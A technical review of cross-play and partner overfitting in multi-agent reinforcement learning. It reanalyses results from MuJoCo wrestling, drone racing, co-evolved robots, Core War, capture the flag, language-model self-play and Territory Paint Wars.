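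Drone racing offers a better comparison, because Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained drones with and without a rival under the same reward. Drones earned points for passing through gates, and more points for getting there first. On the harder of two simulated tracks with obstacles, a drone that had trained alone finished none of its 50 three-lap runs. The drone that had trained with a rival could fly this track, and across all tracks it won an average of 91% of its simulated races against drones from three other training methods. It therefore learned flying skills from competition that the drone training alone did not learn from the same reward.

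Its skill still depended partly on how its opponents behaved. On the simpler track without obstacles, it won only 62% of its races against the drone that had trained alone. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that opponents in such races often collided with it or flew erratically, in ways it had not seen during training. In tests with real drones, one opponent flew so badly that it consistently lost to the others. The competitively trained drone raced it three times and crashed each time, twice while clearly in the lead.

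## The released MuJoCo agents played across seeds

OpenAI published some of its trained agents along with the MuJoCo games. Gleave and colleagues played these agents against each other, with 1,000 games per pairing. Because the agents beat a range of opponents, they concluded that the agents did not depend on their training partners. The evidence for this is mixed, since one of the three humanoid wrestlers lost more than 62% of its games to a wrestler from another training run, and OpenAI had released agents from only one run for You Shall Not Pass.

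### The available pairings

Gleave and colleagues ran these games to get a baseline, not to study cross-play. They planned to train new opponents to beat the released agents, and first needed to know how often an ordinary opponent would win. They tested the released agents against each other, an opponent that moved at random, and a limp one that never used its motors.

The released agents had trained in pairs, each against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Both robots receive new motor commands at each time step.

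| Game | Released runs | Same-run pairings | Cross-run pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Humanoid sumo | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ant sumo | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Kick and Defend has more cross-run pairings than humanoid sumo because kicker 1 against goalkeeper 2 is a different contest from kicker 2 against goalkeeper 1. In sumo, both wrestlers have the same role, so swapping them doesn't create a new pairing, and a same-run pairing is a wrestler against a copy of itself.

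### Averages can hide adaptation on both sides

Gleave and colleagues did not calculate average results for same-run and cross-run pairings, and these averages would be less informative here than in laser tag. In sumo, they can show only whether cross-run games end in draws more often. Suppose 10% of same-run games and 30% of cross-run games are draws. The average win rate then falls from 45% to 35%, and so does the average loss rate.

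In Kick and Defend, the average can shift in favour of one role, but that shift measures only the difference between the two players' adaptations to each other. Suppose a kicker scores 20 percentage points more often against its own goalkeeper because it has learned where that goalkeeper dives, and the goalkeeper saves 20 points more because it has learned where that kicker aims. Against unfamiliar opponents, both lose their advantage and the scoring rate stays the same, so the matrix would look flat even though both players had overfitted heavily.

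Three runs are also too few to rule out chance, even with the clearest possible result. Three kickers can be matched one-to-one with three goalkeepers in six ways. If training together made no difference, the matching that keeps training partners together would have the highest average save rate about one time in six. With five runs, as in laser tag, the figure is one in 120.

### A humanoid wrestler that lost to a stranger

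Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against each humanoid wrestler. The adversaries won 88% of their games against wrestler 1, 62% against wrestler 2 and 45% against wrestler 3. Against wrestlers 2 and 3, at least one released wrestler did better than the adversary.

At least one released wrestler beat wrestler 2 in more than 62% of their games. That opponent must have come from another run, because two copies of the same player would win equally often, so neither could win more than half the time. We can't conclude the same about wrestler 3's opponent, since a copy of wrestler 3 could win more than 45% of the time.

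Wrestler 2 therefore lost more than 62% of its games against this independently trained opponent, compared with at most half against a copy of itself. Over 1,000 games, chance rarely changes a win rate by more than about three percentage points. If we count a draw as half a win, wrestler 2 scored less than 38% against this opponent. An equilibrium strategy in a symmetric game averages at least 50% against any opponent, so wrestler 2 was exploitable by more than 12 percentage points.

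But it may have lost simply because it was the weaker wrestler. Gleave and colleagues also made a small rule change that could have contributed. They counted a fall without contact as a loss instead of a draw, so a wrestler with poor balance would lose some games whatever its opponent did.

Gleave said in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) that the released opponents had "quite different win rates against each other". Filan had suggested that a sumo wrestler might specialise in either pushing opponents out of the ring or tipping them over, and Gleave thought there was a little of this. Different win rates alone don't show specialisation, because they would also appear if some wrestlers were better than others.

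The three cross-run results in humanoid sumo allow one check of whether general strength alone explains who wins. Suppose wrestler A wins 60% of its decided games against B (odds of 1.5 to 1), and B wins 70% of its decided games against C (odds of 2.33 to 1). If the wrestlers differ only in general strength, as the usual rating systems assume, the odds multiply, and A should beat C with odds of 3.5 to 1, or in 78% of their decided games. If A won only half of those games, C's style must have been especially effective against A. The four ants have six cross-run results, which allow three such checks.

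### Winning against a range of opponents

Gleave and colleagues write that the MuJoCo agents, unlike the laser tag agents, "win against a range of opponents, and so are not coupled" to their training partners.

The opponents included random and limp agents, which won less than 1% of their games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. The released agents could clearly do the basic task against an opponent that behaved nothing like their training partner. This is good evidence against general weakness, but not against dependence on habits shared with the training partner, because an agent that relies on those habits could still run past a blocker lying on the ground.

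In Kick and Defend, the random and limp goalkeepers won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. The kicker is probably weak if it fails this often against goalkeepers that don't try to block the ball. Alternatively, observing a collapsed goalkeeper may have disrupted its behavior. Measuring how often the kicker scores into an empty goal, with its inputs for the goalkeeper's position held at typical values, could distinguish these explanations.

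The You Shall Not Pass tests included no ordinary opponent from another training run, so they would not have shown whether the runner depended heavily on how its one training partner blocked.

The MuJoCo games also rule out a failure that may have affected laser tag. On the larger laser tag maps, independently trained agents could score little because they rarely met. In sumo the agents share a small ring, and in the other games the opponent's location is predictable. Even agents with narrow habits would therefore interact with an unfamiliar opponent, and one of them would usually win.

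### Why the makers saw overfitting

There are several ways to reconcile this judgement with the overfitting that Bansal and colleagues reported after very long training.

The simplest explanation is that the two teams used different standards. Suppose an agent wins 75% of its games against its training partner and 55% against agents from other runs. It meets Gleave and colleagues' standard because it beats a range of opponents, but it also shows the large drop against unfamiliar opponents that worried Bansal and colleagues.

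Bansal and colleagues may also have had agents other than the released ones in mind. They did not say how long "very long" training was, so OpenAI may have stopped training the released agents before the problem became serious. The released agents also trained against old versions of their opponents, which gives some protection against overfitting to the latest one. Bansal and colleagues may have seen the worst failures in agents trained without that protection.

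It is unclear how OpenAI chose which agents to publish, and this selection could also affect the results. Developers releasing agents have a reason to leave out runs that went badly, most obviously an agent that failed against every unfamiliar opponent. If OpenAI did this, the released agents would do better in cross-play than a typical run of the same program.

One could test the effect of training time by training several new runs, saving each policy at regular intervals and playing the saved policies across runs. If Bansal and colleagues are right, agents should at first get better against opponents from other runs and later get worse, even while they remain competitive with their training partners.

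### Reading an agent's network during play

Gleave and colleagues also examined the agents' neural networks, which turn observations into motor commands through several layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron's output is called its activation. The researchers recorded 128 activations from one agent in each game at every time step, then compared how unusual these were against different opponents.

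The method works as follows:

1. Let agent 1 play the normal opponent from its own run and record its activations over 20,000 time steps.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these activations.
3. Record activations from more play against the same opponent, to check what ordinary variation looks like.
4. Record activations against other opponents and calculate how probable the fitted mixture makes them.

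A Gaussian mixture describes data as a set of overlapping clouds. With 20 clouds, the probability density of a set of activations a is

p(a) = w₁N(a; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w₂₀N(a; μ₂₀, Σ₂₀)

Each N is a bell-shaped distribution in 128 dimensions. μ is its centre, Σ gives its spread and tilt, and w is the share of the data that belongs to it. One distribution might cover the moments when a kicker runs up to the ball, and another the moments when it swings its leg. Activations far from every distribution get a very low density.

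The separate recordings in step 3 matter because this model has about 168,000 adjustable numbers and could partly memorise the data it was fitted to. Gleave and colleagues chose 20 clouds after comparing models with 5 to 80.

Agents from other seeds produced activations almost as probable as those in step 3, except in humanoid sumo, where the activations were as improbable as those produced by an opponent moving at random. The trained adversaries produced the least probable activations, but those produced by random opponents were only slightly more probable.

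### Unusual activity and lost games

In humanoid sumo, random opponents were just as unusual as opponents from other seeds, but they won less than 1% of their games. An agent can therefore be in a very unfamiliar situation and still win almost every time, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why humanoid wrestlers lose to opponents from other seeds.

An agent can also lose while its activations look normal. In You Shall Not Pass, the model of normal activations came from games against the runner's own training partner, and the runner lost 47% of those games. A new opponent that played in a familiar style, but better, would also produce normal activations in the runner and win.

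Cause and effect could also run the other way. The network receives the positions and speeds of the agent's own joints and the positions of its opponent's, so an agent that stumbles will probably have unusual activations, whatever made it stumble. It would help to measure activations only at the start of each game, before either player has an advantage, and see whether they predict who wins.

The test also used only agent 1 from each game. In humanoid sumo, agent 2 was the one known to have lost more than 62% of its games to an opponent it hadn't trained against, so the activation results don't show what happened in that pairing.

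The activations are more useful for judging how different the runs were. In Kick and Defend, goalkeepers from other seeds affected kicker 1's network in almost the same way as its own goalkeeper did, so all three had probably learned to move similarly. If so, scoring against all of them is a fairly easy test for a kicker. Humanoid sumo is the harder test, and at least one wrestler did badly in it.

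### When separate runs learn the same style

Agents may also do well across runs in ant sumo because the runs are similar, as Bansal and colleagues suspected. Results from RoboSumo, another sumo game for simulated legged robots, are consistent with this. In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), agents that trained against random past opponents played agents from four other kinds of self-play, and the average win rates were all between 49% and 52%. In a soccer game in the same paper, the same kind of comparison gave averages between 61% and 82%.

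Such even results could mean that the robots all fought alike, or that they fought differently but equally well. Telling which is true would require results for each pair of runs.

Reward design may also push runs towards one style. The ants in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* earn points not only for winning but for moving closer to the other ant and driving it towards the edge of a square arena. These extra points reward attacking in every run, so an ant that waits for its opponent to make a mistake is less likely to emerge. Training ants with and without the extra points, then playing ants from separate runs against each other, would show whether the points reduce a cross-play drop by making the runs more alike.

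### An opponent trained to win

An agent that does well in cross-play can still lose badly to a trained adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary that never stood up won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker, so the blocker's side alone adds at least 39 percentage points to the original pair's NashConv. A later reimplementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reached 71%, still far above the normal blocker's rate.

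The runner's own training partner could not have revealed this weakness, even with more practice. Gleave told Filan that when the team kept training normal opponents against the frozen victims, the opponents did not improve. Small changes to their strategy did not help. The successful adversaries started from random weights and found a completely different way to win.

To find out how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues kept the runner from seeing its opponent's position by fixing those inputs at typical starting values. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

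| Runner | Normal blocker | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Blindfolded | 78% | 1% |

The blindfolded runner almost always got past the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. Against the normal blocker, the blindfold cut the runner's success rate from 53% to 22%, so much of the runner's success there came from reacting to its opponent. It had learned those reactions against a blocker from a single training run, and they hurt its performance against an opponent that moved very differently.

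When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against only the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against its original opponent. Training it against both worked better, although the original opponent's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners by lying on the ground and tripping them.

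The humanoid wrestlers were harder to attack in this way because an adversary that fell over would lose at once, so the adversaries learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. Wrestler 1 usually fell while trying to tackle its kneeling opponent. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), which used the same released agents, describes normal wrestlers as closing in and butting each other, so wrestler 1 may have had little practice against an opponent that stayed put. Against the ants, adversaries won at most 12% of their games. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with an ant's body has fewer ways to affect what its victim sees, but Gleave acknowledged to Filan that ants are also much harder to topple.

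Wrestler 2 lost more often to an ordinary wrestler from another training run than to the adversary trained to beat it, so cross-play can expose weaknesses that a particular attack misses.

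## Evolved strategies tested on opponents they never trained against

Artificial evolution can also produce competitive strategies, by making altered copies of existing ones and keeping those that score best against their opponents. *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (Miconi, 2009) distinguishes local progress against current opponents, historical progress against past opponents, and global progress against all possible opponents. Only global progress concerns opponents from outside the run. Nobody can test a strategy against every possible opponent, so researchers estimate global progress using opponents from other runs or opponents written by people.

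Evolving agents can improve against past opponents (historical progress) without improving against opponents in general (global progress). *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which predator and prey robots evolved against an archive of all past champions. The robots kept improving against the archive but were less effective than robots that had evolved without one.

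### Predators, prey and validation opponents

In Simione and Nolfi's own experiment, a predator and a prey start face to face in a walled arena 3 metres square. Both are simulated wheeled robots 17 cm wide. The predator has 100 seconds to touch the prey and scores more the sooner it does. The prey's score is 1 minus the predator's, so the game is constant-sum. A small neural network controls each robot, and a mutation replaces 2% of the network's 442 numbers with random values.

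There are 80 predators and 80 prey, which take turns to evolve. When it is the predators' turn, each phase works as follows:

1. Sort the 80 prey into 10 groups of 8, so that prey in the same group do well and badly against the same predators. Pick the best prey from each group.
2. For each of these 10 prey, copy the predator that does best against it.
3. For 100 generations, mutate each copy and keep the mutant if it scores at least as well against the 10 prey.
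4. Score the 80 original predators and the 10 evolved ones against all 80 prey, giving more weight to strong prey. Keep the best 80.

The 70 prey that take no part in step 3 are the validation opponents. Suppose a predator averages 0.40 against all 80 prey, and its evolved copy scores 0.60 against the 10 prey it trained against but only 0.35 against the other 70. The copy looks much better in step 3, but it averages 0.38 against all 80, so without the extra weights it would rank below the original in step 4.

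Validation opponents come from the same run and help decide which predators survive, so they are not held-out opponents in the sense used here. Simione and Nolfi acknowledge that doing well against a limited number of them doesn't guarantee global progress.

They compared this filtered method with ordinary co-evolution, in which all 80 robots evolve against all 80 opponents. A third, simplified version kept the filter but chose the 10 opponents with the highest average scores and left out the weights. Each version had five runs of 150,000 generations.

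### Results against other runs and later generations

Simione and Nolfi tested robots against opponents from other runs, but only at the end of evolution. Predators from the filtered method scored significantly higher against prey from the ordinary and simplified versions than against filtered prey. Filtered prey also did better against predators from the other two versions.

This is the opposite of a cross-play drop, but it mainly shows that the other methods produced weaker opponents. To measure how much the filtered robots depended on opponents from their own run, we would need to compare their scores within and between runs of the filtered method, where opponents should be about equally strong. Simione and Nolfi don't report that comparison.

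Their other test covered the whole course of evolution but used only opponents from the same run. They took robots from every 10,000th generation and played them against opponents from generation 150,000. By this measure, the filtered method made progress up to generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. The simplified version made progress up to generation 90,000 for predators and 110,000 for prey. Ordinary co-evolution made no lasting progress. The ranking was similar when they put an obstacle in the middle of the arena.

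These generation numbers are approximate. Predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against the final prey than those from generation 30,000, but predators from generation 140,000 did not do significantly better than those from generation 40,000. With only five runs per method, slow progress could easily have gone undetected.

The early predators had never faced the final prey, but they had faced the ancestors of those prey. Miconi lists this kind of comparison between generations, called a master tournament, among the standard methods that use the training set as a test set.

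The reason the filter helped so much is also unclear. Ordinary co-evolution already scored every robot against all 80 opponents, so a mutation that gained against 10 and lost against 70 should usually have failed there too. The filtered method also replaces at most 10 of the 80 robots in a phase, whereas ordinary co-evolution can change all of them. Older strategies therefore stay in the population longer, which may give some of the benefits of an archive. Simione and Nolfi cite evidence that robots evolve better when their environment changes at a moderate pace.

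### Forty predators against forty prey

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, relied much more on opponents from other runs. It compared a revised version of the filtered method with three methods that keep archives of past opponents. Each method had ten runs and the same total amount of simulated play. The experimenters then played the best predator from each of the 40 runs against the best prey from every run.

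| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Archive that discards weak opponents | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive shared by ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Filtered method | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Only 40 of the 1,600 pairings were between robots from the same run, so these averages are almost entirely cross-play scores. They are much better evidence of global progress than a comparison between generations. The shared archive also beat the single-population archive, which is consistent with the finding that laser tag agents benefited from training against mixtures of opponents.

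However, the scores had standard deviations of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that many pairings were very one-sided. An agent with a high average against unfamiliar opponents can still be helpless against one of them. One predator from the filtered method was generally effective, but it spun harmlessly on the spot when a prey from another run moved back and forth.

### Core War programs

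Language models can replace random mutation by rewriting a strategy's code. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used one to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other.

A separate program was first evolved against each of 294 programs written by people. For 96.3% of the human-written programs, at least one evolved program won or tied. But each evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average, so most of its gains were specific to the one opponent it trained against.

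Kumar and colleagues then started 96 longer runs, in which each round evolved a new program against champions from earlier rounds. Over the rounds, champions beat or tied a growing share of human-written programs they had never trained against. When each new program faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest, there were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

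The separate runs also became more alike in which human programs they did well or badly against, although their code remained just as varied. This convergence was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. The Core War programs therefore gained general skill and also became more similar across runs, and either change could explain why the laser tag agents that trained against mixtures did better with strangers.

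### Capture the flag

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved strategies for a simulated boat game between two teams of three. A team scores by taking the other side's flag and carrying it back to one of its own corners. Each strategy is a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines. A language model rewrites the program, the simulator plays it against a set of opponents, and the results go into the model's next prompt.

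The paper compared three systems that use language models to rewrite game-playing programs. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve used a fixed set of opponents. FAMOU, the paper's own system, added its best programs to the set of opponents during the run. It also gave more weight to the opponent its current champion did worst against, and retested promising programs over 20 games per opponent instead of 3. Each system ran three times with each of two language models, for 400 rounds of rewriting.

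The five seen opponents were the competition's built-in "hard" bot and four handwritten strategies, apparently the same four that the evolution started from. The five unseen opponents were also handwritten rather than taken from other training runs, and the systems used them only for testing.

The table gives average win rates. The paper reports three of the six rates for seen opponents, and the other three can be calculated from the overall and unseen rates because there are five seen and five unseen opponents.

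| System | Language model | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 |
| FAMOU | Gemini | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 |
| FAMOU | DeepSeek | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 |

Every system did worse against unseen opponents, possibly because those opponents were stronger. But opponent strength can't explain the differences between systems. With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against seen opponents but 27.5 points worse than FAMOU against the same five unseen opponents.

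Comparing the two language models makes the overfitting even clearer, because DeepSeek, the stronger coding model, mostly improved results against the fixed set of opponents used in training. Switching ShinkaEvolve from Gemini to DeepSeek raised its win rate by about 26 points against seen opponents but by less than one point against unseen opponents. For OpenEvolve, the gains were about 24 points against seen opponents and 5 points against unseen ones.

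### Small drops and weak strategies

A small drop can reflect weak play rather than good generalization. OpenEvolve with Gemini dropped by only 19 points, and Li, Ge and colleagues explain that it did not overfit because it "never learns strong strategies". It won fewer than half its games even against opponents it had trained on, so it had less room to fall.

Whether OpenEvolve with Gemini avoided overfitting depends on how the drop in win rate is measured. Against unseen opponents, its win rate fell by fewer percentage points than that of FAMOU with Gemini, but by a larger proportion (42% versus 32%). The win rate against unseen opponents is easier to interpret than either drop, and FAMOU's was twice as high.

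Li, Ge and colleagues suggest that FAMOU generalised better because its opponents evolved along with it. This is plausible, but FAMOU also used more computing time, and its three special features were all active at once. The researchers removed each feature in turn, with one run each, and measured a score that combined win rate with winning margin. The score fell from 0.521 to 0.450 without the evolving opponents, and to 0.385 without the longer retests. Scores from three games per opponent had almost no correlation with scores from 20 to 40 games, so part of FAMOU's advantage may be that the retests helped it select good programs rather than lucky ones. These tests didn't separate the scores for seen and unseen opponents.

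### Evolved strategies against each other

Li, Ge and colleagues also played the best strategies from the six combinations of system and language model against each other, in a 6 by 6 matrix averaged over three runs. Each pairing had 20 games with each side as the blue team, for a total of 1,800 games. That total leaves no games between strategies from the same combination, so the matrix can't show whether a strategy did worse against unfamiliar opponents than against those from its own run.

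FAMOU with DeepSeek had the highest average win rate, at 69.8%, but some other results differed from the earlier ranking. With DeepSeek, OpenEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve head-to-head, although it had done worse against the ten test opponents. Even results against unseen handwritten strategies therefore don't fully predict how a strategy will do against other evolved ones.

The strategies in the matrix are not fully independent, because they all descend from the same handwritten programs and only two language models rewrote them. A FAMOU strategy faced a tougher test at a 2026 competition, where it placed first in the round-robin with real boats and third in simulation.

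### Language models trained by self-play

Language models can also learn games by playing copies of themselves. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same small model. One trained only on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a trading game. The other trained on those three games and 26 new ones that a language model had designed. Each version first learned to imitate a larger model playing its set of games, then practised by self-play. The two versions also used different learning rules during self-play.

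The versions then played each other on 54 game variants that neither had trained on. The version with more games beat the three-game version in 62.7% of 702 best-of-three series.

A model would win about half its series against an identical copy, and the three-game version won less than that against an opponent it had never trained against. But much of this shortfall was probably due to general weakness. The three-game version lost a quarter of its board games by choosing an occupied square or writing too long an answer. It was also at a disadvantage because it had practised at most three of the 18 families of games that the 54 variants came from, while the other version had practised related variants from all 18.

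Li, Zhang and colleagues caution that self-play did not create this ranking. They tested both versions against a third model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before and after self-play:

| Version | Series won before self-play | Series won after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three games | 26.7% | 33.5% |
| Three games plus 26 new ones | 39.7% | 42.5% |

The version with more games was already 13 points ahead before self-play, which narrowed its lead to 9. The paper reports no match between the two versions before self-play, so we can't tell how self-play changed the head-to-head result.

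*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several self-play training methods by having the resulting models play each other at Taboo, a game in which an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word and the defender tries to identify the word first. The paper's proposed method, which accounts for how the opponent will learn in response, won more often in both roles than the standard methods. The results are averages for each method, so they show which methods produced stronger players but not whether any model did worse against unfamiliar opponents than against a copy of itself.

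Even that comparison would need careful interpretation, because opponents can differ in skill. *SocialGym* (2026) tested language models on Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly play as werewolves among a majority of villagers. As werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against itself. The experimenters had not trained it on the game, so it had no training partner to adapt to. A likely reason for the 52-point difference is that GPT-5-mini is also a better villager than the other models, which makes it harder for its own werewolves to beat.

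## A painting game in which a balanced pair loses to random play

Bansal and colleagues said that MuJoCo agents overfitted after very long training, but gave no win rates for them. Singh measured a similar failure in a much simpler game, *Territory Paint Wars*. Over 4,000 episodes of training, an agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6%, while its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%. Singh attributes the fall to overfitting and reports a simple remedy. The study did not test agents from different runs against each other.

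### Before and after the collapse

Two players move around a 10 by 10 board for 250 steps, painting tiles and locking them, and the player with more territory wins. The players are independent learners, each training its own neural network with PPO.

Singh's first agent trained for 84,000 episodes but won only 26.8% of its games against random play. Singh traced this to five mistakes in the program. One was that the program repeated the bonus for a locked tile at every later step, so a tile locked at step 50 earned the bonus about 200 more times.

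The collapse came between episodes 8,000 and 12,000, after Singh had corrected these mistakes. Even a test of 100 games is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, so luck in the test games can't explain a fall of 52 points.

As a remedy, Singh replaced the partner with a random player in 20% of training episodes. Singh also removed other parts of this improved program one at a time to see which mattered.

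| Training program | Random play in training | Win rate against random play |
|---|---|---|
| First version | None | 26.8% |
| Corrected, episode 8,000 | None | 73.5% |
| Corrected, episode 12,000 | None | 21.6% |
| With the remedy, average of 10 seeds | 20% of episodes | 77.1% (± 12.6) |
| With the remedy, no reward for winning | 20% of episodes | 87.1% |
| With the remedy, inputs not scaled | 20% of episodes | 12.6% |
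| With the remedy, simpler credit assignment | 20% of episodes | 9.6% |

The last three rows all come from the same seed, which with the full program had given the best result of the ten, 93.9%.

### Why the partner's score gave no warning

Leaving out draws, Singh's agent fell roughly 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, from about 177 points above the random player to 224 below it. A 100-point lead on that scale predicts winning about 64% of games. If the agent's partner also fell by 400 points, the two would still split their games evenly, and their results against each other would not show the decline.

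Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a manual page for the game engine Singh used, recommends tracking progress in adversarial games with Elo ratings instead of rewards. But ratings based only on games between two partners wouldn't have helped here, because players who each win half their games keep the same ratings. Some of the games need to be against opponents that don't change. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, plays saved versions of its agents against a fixed pool of opponents.

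An agent's win rate against its training partner can also greatly overstate how well it plays. When Singh left the network's inputs unscaled, the agent was winning 97–100% of its recent games against its partner by episode 8,400, but at the end of training it won 12.6% of its games against random play.

Singh writes that both agents adapted to each other equally, but the saved agents listed for the 10-seed test all come from one side, pink. Pink's opponent in the collapsed run is worth testing too. If it also lost to random play, both agents had probably become weak. If it still beat random play easily, pink must have held it to 50% by learning its particular habits.

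### An equilibrium of two specialists?

Singh describes the collapsed pair as having reached a "mutually specialised equilibrium", but the partner, which won about half its games, could have won as many as 78% by moving at random. The tested agent was therefore exploitable by up to 28 percentage points, and a trained opponent might have done better than random play.

This rules out an equilibrium in the game as Singh scored it, unless many games were drawn. An equilibrium strategy would at least break even against random play, and an agent that won 21.6% of its games would have had to draw about 57% of them to do that. That many draws seems unlikely on a board of 100 tiles.

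The partner may have missed this opportunity because PPO changes a policy in small steps. If it moved gradually toward random play, it might get worse before it got better. Gleave and colleagues saw something similar when normal opponents didn't improve with further training against a frozen victim. Singh's pair may have been stuck at a point where no small change helped either player, but that is a much weaker condition than equilibrium.

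The pair may also not have settled. Rudolph and colleagues note that plain self-play with methods such as PPO generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves. If Singh's agents were cycling, the win rate against random play might have recovered by episode 16,000 and then fallen again. Testing a longer run every thousand episodes would show whether this happens.

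The same study suggests a different remedy, which is to strengthen the small incentive PPO usually includes to keep an agent's actions varied. A number called the entropy coefficient sets the strength of this incentive. Across their five games, Rudolph and colleagues found the lowest exploitability with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while Singh used 0.01, a common default. The best value depends on the size of the rewards, so their range may not carry over to Singh's game, but a stronger incentive might have prevented the collapse without any random opponent.

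### The rewards used in training

In training, the agents earned bonuses for gaining and locking tiles during play, then received 1 point for a win or lost 1 for a loss at the end. The program discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so at the first step the final result counted for only 0.99²⁴⁹, or about 8%, of its full value. This reduced the 2-point difference between winning and losing to about 0.16 points. If each tile earned 0.1 points (an invented figure), painting two extra tiles straight away would be worth more than winning rather than losing.

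An equilibrium strategy for that game won't necessarily do well in the game as scored. For example, an agent might collect tiles early and lose them later. If painting over an opponent's tile earns a bonus but doesn't reduce the opponent's reward, the training game is also general-sum. Two partners could then both collect points by repeatedly painting over each other's tiles, which wouldn't work with a random player. Adding up both agents' rewards would help check for this. If the total rose between episodes 8,000 and 12,000 while both agents got worse against random play, they had probably found a way to earn bonuses together.

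But the bonuses are probably not the main cause, because an agent can pursue them and still beat a random player comfortably. The agent that trained with the remedy and was rewarded only with the bonuses, not for winning, won 87.1% of its games against random play. The agent that later collapsed had also been winning 73.5% at episode 8,000 with the same rewards.

That doesn't show whether the collapsed pair was at equilibrium in the game it trained on. To find out, one could replace the partner with a random player and record the training reward as well as the winner. If the random player collected more reward than the partner normally did, the pair was not at equilibrium in that game either.

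### Could the learning algorithm have failed?

Overfitting to a partner does not easily explain the losses of two agents in the table. They had trained against random play in a fifth of their episodes, or about 2,400 games, and still lost to it roughly nine times in ten. One had unscaled inputs, and the other used a simpler way of working out which actions had led to reward.

Singh suggests that the agent with unscaled inputs overfitted to its partner even faster than the original one. However, the agent's results seem inconsistent. It reportedly won 97–100% of its games, but an agent that won only 12.6% of its training games against random play could not have exceeded about 83% with those games included. So either the 97–100% figure leaves those games out, or the agent became much worse after episode 8,400, or the test differed from training in some way. For example, the test program may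 have scaled the inputs for an agent trained on unscaled ones.

PPO can also collapse when there is no opponent. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained single agents for long periods on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Performance collapsed in three of six Atari games and three of four robot tasks. Most neurons in the network's last hidden layer had stopped responding, and the agent chose its actions almost uniformly at random.

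Singh's agent can't have collapsed completely in this way, because a random player should break even against another random player, and the agent did considerably worse. It must have been doing something systematically harmful, though a partial collapse is still possible. Moalla and colleagues found that the problem gets worse when the data an agent learns from keeps changing, as it can when its partner is also learning.

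A simple control would be to train an agent against only the random player for 12,000 episodes. If its win rate still fell, the partner would not be the cause.

### Testing on an opponent from training

The random player was a held-out opponent when Singh measured the collapse, but the remedy made it one of the agent's training opponents. The 21.6% therefore measures how well an agent plays against an unfamiliar opponent, while the 77.1% measures how well agents play against one they have trained against.

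The Melting Pot tests for multi-agent learning avoid this problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses its test opponents only for evaluation. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) lets researchers train agents however they like but calls training on the test set cheating. By that standard, Singh's remedy is an acceptable way to train agents, but it needs a different test.

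An agent could do well on Singh's test without learning anything general. Random movement is easy to recognise, so the agent might learn one routine for the random player and keep another that works only with its partner. It might then do as badly as before against a third opponent. Gleave and colleagues had this problem with their retrained runners, which new adversaries soon beat.

Singh argues instead that random play exposes the agent to a wider range of opponent behaviour, which helps it against other opponents. This is plausible, because a random player leaves the board in positions that a skilled partner rarely would, but the 77.1% result is consistent with both explanations.

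Beating random play is also weak evidence of skill. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, tested agents in a four-player card game, where an average player wins 25% of the time. The best agent won 90.1% of its games against three random players but only 43.5% against three copies of a stronger scripted player. It had trained only against its own current policy, so plain self-play doesn't always lead to a collapse like the one Singh reported.

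Practice against the test opponent didn't help much in that game. An agent that trained only against the stronger scripted player won 37.8% of its games against that player, a smaller share than the self-play agent won. Patwa ran each version only once, so the order could be due to chance.

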